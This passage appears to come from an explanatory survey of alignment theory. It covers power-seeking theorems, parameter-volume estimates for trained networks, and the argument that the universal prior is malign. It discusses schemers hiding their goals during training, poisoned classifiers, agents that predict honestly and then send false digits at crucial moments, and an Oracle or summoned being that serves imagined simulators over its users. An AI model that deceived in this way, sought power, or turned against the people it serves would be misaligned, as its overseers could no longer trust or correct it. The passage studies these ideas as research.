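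The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and acts optimally, whereas most real tasks hide some information and learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues warn that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. They add that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, although it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

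*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli) extends the approach to agents that don't act optimally, provided that changing their goals can redirect them. Suppose three of four end states lie to the right, and an agent reaches its favourite 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Averaged over all relabellings of the end states, it still goes right 3/4 of the time, because each end state takes every place in its ranking equally often. The same is true of an agent that seeks its lowest-ranked end state. But an agent that goes left out of habit, whatever the rewards, never goes right. Whether the result applies to a trained system therefore depends on how closely the system resembles something with a replaceable goal.

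Turner later became much more sceptical about applying these results to trained systems. He sees training rewards as a tool for adjusting a network, which doesn't necessarily try to obtain them. He has called the focus on optimal policies a serious error and described his two papers as irrelevant counting arguments. He still thinks the theorems may be informative about systems that plan with an internal utility function, but showing that a particular system has one takes evidence from that system.

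Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- **Goal realization.** Some things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit.** A wide range of agents would try to get those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit.** They would do so to an extent that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity.

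Thorstad argues that the power-seeking theorems do not establish the catastrophic claim. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The example with four end states supports his argument, since it contains nobody the agent could take anything from. Turner and colleagues also say they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would disempower others.

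A defender could reply that an agent needs a suitable goal to refrain from robbing banks, and that such goals may be rare. Thorstad doubts that trained systems would have goals crude enough to allow robbery. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands the instruction's intended limits, but weaker evidence about its goals, since a model hiding its real goals would give the same answer.

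### How much of parameter space a trained network occupies

If training works like a random draw from the parameter settings that fit the data, one could measure how likely it is to produce each kind of network. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) presents a method for part of this. Developers usually give a network random parameters before training starts, and the method estimates the chance that such parameters would be close to those of a particular trained network and produce almost exactly the same behavior.

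Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained network and change its parameters in a random direction until its predictions differ by more than a fixed amount. They repeat this in many directions, usually 100, and combine the distances to estimate the volume of the region within that limit, weighted by how likely each parameter setting is at the start of training. Volume grows extremely fast with distance when there are many parameters. With a million parameters, a direction that extends just 1% further counts for about 10^4,321 times as much. A few rare directions can therefore account for almost all the volume, and a random sample will usually miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by using information from training to sample more often in directions where the network's behaviour changes slowly.

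They tested the method on a small network that reads handwritten digits, an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, and the language model Pythia 31M. For Pythia, they estimated the chance at about one in 10^360,000,000. The universal prior assigns this weight to a program of about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 40 bits for each parameter. An untrained network is almost never a working language model, so a random draw of parameters is very weak evidence of what training will produce.

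The comparisons between networks are more useful. Scherlis and Belrose trained a poisoned version of the image classifier, using a method like Belrose and Pope's. It ended up with a smaller volume than the ordinary version. Its volume was larger for much of training because it was learning more slowly, but this changed after around 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit. Volume also tended to shrink during training, as expected if a network that has learned more needs a longer description.

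These results fit what Scherlis and Belrose call the volume hypothesis. It holds that a network's design gives simple functions more room in parameter space, and that the probability of training arriving at a particular function that fits the data is roughly proportional to the volume of settings that produce it. In the strongest version, training samples the settings that fit the data exactly as Bayes' rule would. Scherlis and Belrose think this version is probably false for real networks, and find it more plausible that volume determines how often training ends up in one large region or another. Earlier work by Chiang and colleagues gives the hypothesis some support. They guessed parameters at random until a network fitted its training data, and on very simple tasks the resulting networks handled new examples about as well as those from ordinary training.

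The estimates are still too uncertain to settle an argument about goals. Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close they are to the true volumes, and an error of 0.1% in the exponent for Pythia would change the probability by a factor of 10^360,000. The method also measures only the region around one trained network, although distant parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. In many networks, for example, swapping two internal units and their connections changes the parameters but not the output.

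Scherlis and Belrose compared networks that generalise well with networks that overfit, but did not compare networks with different goals. They suggest measuring the volume of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour, which would almost exactly equal the probability that training produces it. Applying this to schemers would also require a way to recognise them, since they behave like other systems during training.

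## Agents that arise inside the universal prior

A random draw can produce an agent directly, as a policy, a planner with a goal or a set of network parameters. It can also produce agents indirectly, through a short program that computes a whole universe. Agents may evolve inside that universe even though nothing in the program describes them. The universal prior can give such a program a high weight because the weight depends only on the program's length, not on how long it runs.

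In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that these agents might work out that someone was using the universal prior to make important decisions, and influence its predictions to serve their own goals, so he called the prior "malign". Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops the argument and estimates how short the programs could be.

### How short a universe can be

Xu uses the Game of Life, the grid of cells in which Orseau and Ring placed their embedded agent. Its rules take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the programming language, and Xu counts the shortest version as about 4 bytes of information. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and 2 bytes for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals. He rounds the total of about 14 bytes up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

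The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Xu points out that a 10-cell pattern can grow forever, and that a 12-cell pattern can copy itself in a variant of the game. Neither fact shows that any of the 2⁶⁴ patterns in the square would lead to intelligent life. Our universe may be better evidence, because if a short program can compute its laws and starting conditions, then at least one short program contains agents.

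A weaker claim, that a short program can contain agents, needs no assumptions about physics. A short program can run all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, so it eventually runs every computable agent in every computable environment. But picking one agent out of this computation takes about as many bits as describing that agent from scratch, so an agent can appear inside a short program without having much weight in the prior.

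### How the agents could influence a prediction

Suppose people on Earth use the universal prior to predict the digits from a camera, and will make an important decision based on the predictions. Christiano's argument then has six steps:

1. Agents evolve in a simple universe, spread through it and discover its laws.
2. They notice that these laws have a short description. Programs that compute their universe and print digits read from some part of it must therefore have noticeable weight in the universal prior.
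3. They work out the simplest ways to read digits from their universe, such as sampling one cell at regular intervals, and take control of those places. Each such way of reading digits is an output channel.
4. They study other possible universes, looking for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions.
5. They choose the camera's data and reproduce it through their channel. A program that reads this channel now predicts the camera correctly, so it survives while other hypotheses fail.
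6. At the crucial moment, they send digits that lead the people on Earth to a decision the agents prefer.

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then starts to deceive need not be longer than one that always predicts correctly, because it contains no instruction to deceive. The agents choose to deceive, and their choice follows from the laws of their universe.

He compares this with an imaginary version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, and one command runs quoted text as ordinary Python. The shortest version of nearly any program therefore uses that command and loses any safety features the new language added. Similarly, the shortest description of events on Earth might work by first describing another universe.

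### The comparison in bits

The argument works only if the description that goes through another universe is short enough to compete with a direct one. The figures in this table are purely hypothetical:

| Part of the description | Bits if the program reads the camera directly | Bits if it goes through another universe |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 300 | 130 |
| Where, when and how to read the digits | 700 | 70 |
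| Agents decide to do this, with probability of about 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| They choose this camera from about a trillion targets | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 |

With these numbers, the indirect description has 2⁷⁵⁰ times the weight of the direct one. But if the simplest channel the agents could control took 900 bits instead of 70, the indirect description would total 1,080 bits, and the direct one would have 2⁸⁰ times its weight.

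Christiano expects the second row to favour the agents. A program that reads the camera directly has to find one small object on one planet and translate its electrical state into digits, and the camera's importance to its users doesn't make it easier to find. The agents can put their digits wherever a program could most easily read them. They find the camera themselves by looking for important decisions, so the program doesn't have to specify where the camera is.

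They can also concentrate on the predictors they are most likely to influence. A predictor whose reference machine gives their universe a long description isn't worth their effort. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable machine, and that perhaps one decision in 1,000 is important. Ignoring all the others would save the agents 30 to 40 bits.

A program might get the same advantage without any agents, by searching for important data and predicting it honestly. One critic guessed that such a program would take about 30 bits, while the steps involving agents would take about 96, but the critic's ranges for each step were wide enough to reverse this order. Christiano thinks the program without agents would be longer because it would have to contain a description of the universal prior, which he expects to take more bits than describing a simple universe.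 Nobody has calculated either length.

Solomonoff's bound limits the total error that the agents could cause but not its timing, so they could save their false digits for the most important moments. If the agents start with an advantage of 750 bits and sometimes give a false digit even odds, they lose one bit of that advantage each time, so they could do this 750 times before the direct description caught up. In a discussion of the argument, one commenter relied on such bounds, and another answered that a hypothesis with goals can delay a false prediction indefinitely.

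### Whether the agents could control a channel

Agents inside a program cannot see what it prints. If the program prints 1 when a certain cell is on, another program of the same length may print 0 when that cell is on. One critic argues that the agents therefore cannot know what message they are sending, and that their best guess about the output channel would be extremely unlikely to be right.

Christiano replies that the agents don't need to know how their code will be read. They can send the camera's entire record in some code and then add the false digit in the same code. Any program that reads the code the wrong way round gets the record wrong and soon loses its weight, while a program that reads it correctly also gets the false digit. The agents lose only about one bit by not knowing which way round the code will be read. They can also send the message through many channels at once.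 They won't control most possible channels, but Christiano's argument only requires the ones they do control to have more weight than the direct description of the camera.

The simplest channels may also start printing before any agents have evolved, in which case the first digits will almost certainly be wrong. Xu reports Christiano's answer that the direct description has a similar problem, because it must specify when the camera's record begins. Some very large numbers also have short descriptions, so specifying a late start need not take many bits.

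Even agents who could control a channel might have better uses for their resources, since finding out how other universes use the prior could take an enormous amount of computation. Agents with opposing goals might also cancel one another out. Xu thinks one universe could still dominate, because a universe ten bits simpler than its nearest rival has about 1,000 times the weight. If 100 universes were equally simple, each could try to influence the prior with a probability of 1%, so that on average one would try. Everyone might also recognise the danger and avoid using the prior, which would leave the agents with nobody to influence.

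### Predicting someone who uses an uncomputable prior

No program can compute the universal prior, so agents inside a computable universe can't run it or simulate anyone who does. They can simulate only predictors that use a computable substitute, and one critic doubts that this would help them. In practice, people would choose a method that favours fast programs, and a program that computes a universe before printing anything useful is extremely slow. The agents could then understand practical predictors but not influence them, and they could influence only the exact prior, whose users' behaviour they couldn't understand.

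A defender answers that the agents could reason about the prior using approximations, as people do. Practical reasoning also doesn't always favour fast computation, since physicists accept theories whose exact consequences would take far too long to calculate. The agents could therefore plausibly learn general facts about the prior. It is less clear that they could learn which digits a particular camera will record and which false digit would help them. A full simulation of the people using the camera might have to include the prior's hypotheses, one of which is the agents' own universe. The simulated copy of that universe would run more slowly than the original, so by the time it reached a moment when someone read the channel, the agents would already have passed that moment. They would need a shortcut to predict such moments.

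The same critic argues more generally that if one hypothesis could predict the outcome of the whole search for good hypotheses well enough to steer it, there would be no need to run the others. The defender replies with an example in which a government consults ten experts. One expert can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and use this to gain influence, without simulating the government or the other nine experts.

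The example shows that influencing a search can take much less knowledge than carrying it out. It also suggests that the danger would disappear if a predictor already used its computing time as efficiently as possible, because the defender accepts that no agent inside one of its hypotheses could then predict better than the alternatives. Practical predictors are not usually that efficient, so one of their hypotheses might contain a better method of prediction, though that method might not belong to an agent with its own goals.

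### A real chance of being simulated

Perhaps the universal prior would be right to take these agents seriously. If other civilisations simulate ours and might interfere, a good predictor should allow for that, and doing so would not mean the predictor had been attacked. Cole Wyeth, who studied AIXI's embeddedness failures with Hutter, held this view but partly abandoned it in April 2025, for reasons he explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025).

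His reason is that the universal prior does not assume it runs on a computer inside the world it is predicting. It gives weight to digits that come from inside a star or a dust cloud as well as those from a robot's camera, so specifying a camera that belongs to a decision-maker takes many bits. People already know that whoever predicts their universe is part of it, and usually has a body or a machine, so they have no reason to be surprised by this.

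Suppose that locating one camera takes 300 bits among all the places in our universe, but only 60 among decision-makers. Simulators interested in decisions would copy only decision-makers, so a description that goes through their universe needs those 60 bits plus perhaps 150 to specify that universe. At 210 bits in total, it has 2⁹⁰ times the weight of the direct 300-bit description. If the predictor assumed that it belonged to a decision-maker, the direct description would also need only 60 bits and would have 2¹⁵⁰ times the weight of the simulation. The prior can therefore give too much weight to simulators even if they might really exist.

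The number of simulations could also matter. Wyeth quotes a comparison by Wei Dai, who supposes that the simulators' universe has the same laws as ours but a different starting state:

real planet: K(laws) + K(our starting state | laws) + K(location of the planet)

simulation: K(laws) + K(their starting state | laws) + K(location of the simulation)

If the corresponding terms are about equal, each simulation has roughly the same weight as the real planet, and a trillion simulations together have a trillion times its weight. The terms can be equal only if each location takes at least 40 bits, because there aren't enough shorter codes to give a trillion places one each. Dai also assumes that civilisations like ours often go on to run such simulations.

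Wyeth still sees many obstacles. The simulators' universe must be simple, intelligent life must evolve in it fairly soon, and that life must have a great deal of computing power and care about what happens in other universes. The people the simulators target must be able to reason about what the simulators want. If those people keep seeing no interference, they should come to doubt that they are in this kind of simulation, though Wyeth expects this to take a long time. He finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". He compares the argument to saying that because you are a thinking being rather than a rock, a thinking being probably made you and may punish you if you disobey.

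### The same argument without the universal prior

David Matolcsi thinks the universal prior is a distraction. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024), he imagines a superintelligent machine, the Oracle, that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humans ask whether their president will be satisfied in ten years if they go to war with an alien civilisation, and whether the president will be satisfied if they give in to its demands. By ordinary reasoning, war would turn out better.

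But the Oracle reasons that important decisions like this are rare and that a short simulation of an Oracle would take little compute. There may be millions of simulated Oracles for every real one, so it thinks it is probably in a simulation. It concludes that the simulators probably prefer the aliens and will show it a satisfied president only if it recommends giving in, so it predicts that giving in will satisfy the president. If it is the real Oracle, the simulators have changed the outcome of a real dispute without contacting anyone involved.

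Matolcsi matches this story to Christiano's argument. The simulators in the story have a large universe and run many simulations, while Christiano's agents live in a universe with a short description and may need only one simulation, in a place that is easy to specify. The comparison captures the manipulation well, but the two versions have different assumptions. The Oracle must believe that simulators are numerous, whereas the universal prior gives weight to every universe that a short program computes, whether or not it physically exists.

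Matolcsi mainly attributes the Oracle's mistake to the humans asking for a probability when they should have asked about expected value. Suppose there are a million simulated decisions and one real one. Each simulated decision affects something worth 1 unit, while the real one affects planets worth a trillion units. The chance that any given decision is simulated is 99.9999%, but the real one accounts for 99.9999% of the value at stake. Someone who cares about total value should therefore act as if their decision were real.

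This advice helps people decide what to do with a prediction but does not make the prediction more accurate. A commenter on Wyeth's essay suggests another defence, in which an agent refuses to do what its simulators want, so they have no reason to simulate it. Others reply that the agent needs beliefs to decide what to do, and that the manipulation has already affected those beliefs. They don't settle whether a better decision theory could avoid this.

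### What the agents would be like

None of these arguments shows what agents in simple universes usually want. Christiano's argument requires only that some of them want to influence other universes and have enough weight to do so. Xu describes it as closer to a claim that such a universe exists than to a claim about all universes. Even if these agents controlled most of a prediction, they would be a biased sample, because agents who took no interest in other universes would have no deliberate influence on it. In Matolcsi's story, the Oracle concludes that the aliens' values are more common than human ones, but Matolcsi says it could have been the other way round.

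In a review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy proposes the name "metacosmology" for the missing theory. It would study which universes with simple laws produce intelligent life, and what minds and civilisations they produce. It could not predict any one universe in detail, but it might estimate statistical properties of them as a group. Kosoy introduces the idea through a story about wizards who summon an extremely intelligent being to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. It decides the best explanation is that someone in another universe is simulating its point of view, and sets out to serve the simulators instead of the wizards.

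Such a theory would need a measure over agents as well as over universes. Suppose one universe takes 130 bits to describe and contains ten civilisations, and another takes 140 bits and contains a million. If each universe's weight is divided equally among its civilisations, the first universe's civilisations together have 1,024 times the weight of the second's. If every civilisation instead gets its universe's full weight, the second universe's civilisations together have about 98 times the weight of the first's. If the two groups have different values, the choice of rule determines which values are typical.

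In an infinite universe, one cannot simply count civilisations. One could instead give more weight to moments that take fewer bits to locate, as the universal prior does, but Matolcsi finds the consequences bizarre. A friend who accepts this weighting told him that people's experiences began to matter more when humanity created the hottest object in the known universe, because anything near such a conspicuous object is easier to locate.

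Kosoy believes the danger extends beyond the universal prior to any sufficiently powerful AI system that prefers simple explanations, can work out metacosmology, and has hypotheses that refer directly to its own actions and observations. She calls the last property "cartesian", and any agent in Hutter's interaction loop has it. A commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any such argument. Kosoy answered that this is because nobody knows metacosmology yet, and asked the commenter to imagine that it explained the exact values of physical constants that no other theory could explain. That would be strong evidence, but nobody has derived such an explanation so far.

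Kosoy expects that any robust defence will have to remove the cartesian assumption. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, sets out a theory of induction in which hypotheses describe the physical universe and the computations it runs, so that an agent can locate itself among those computations. Kosoy's best guess is that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually converge to the type of mind this theory describes. Even if she is right, minds of that type could still want different things.
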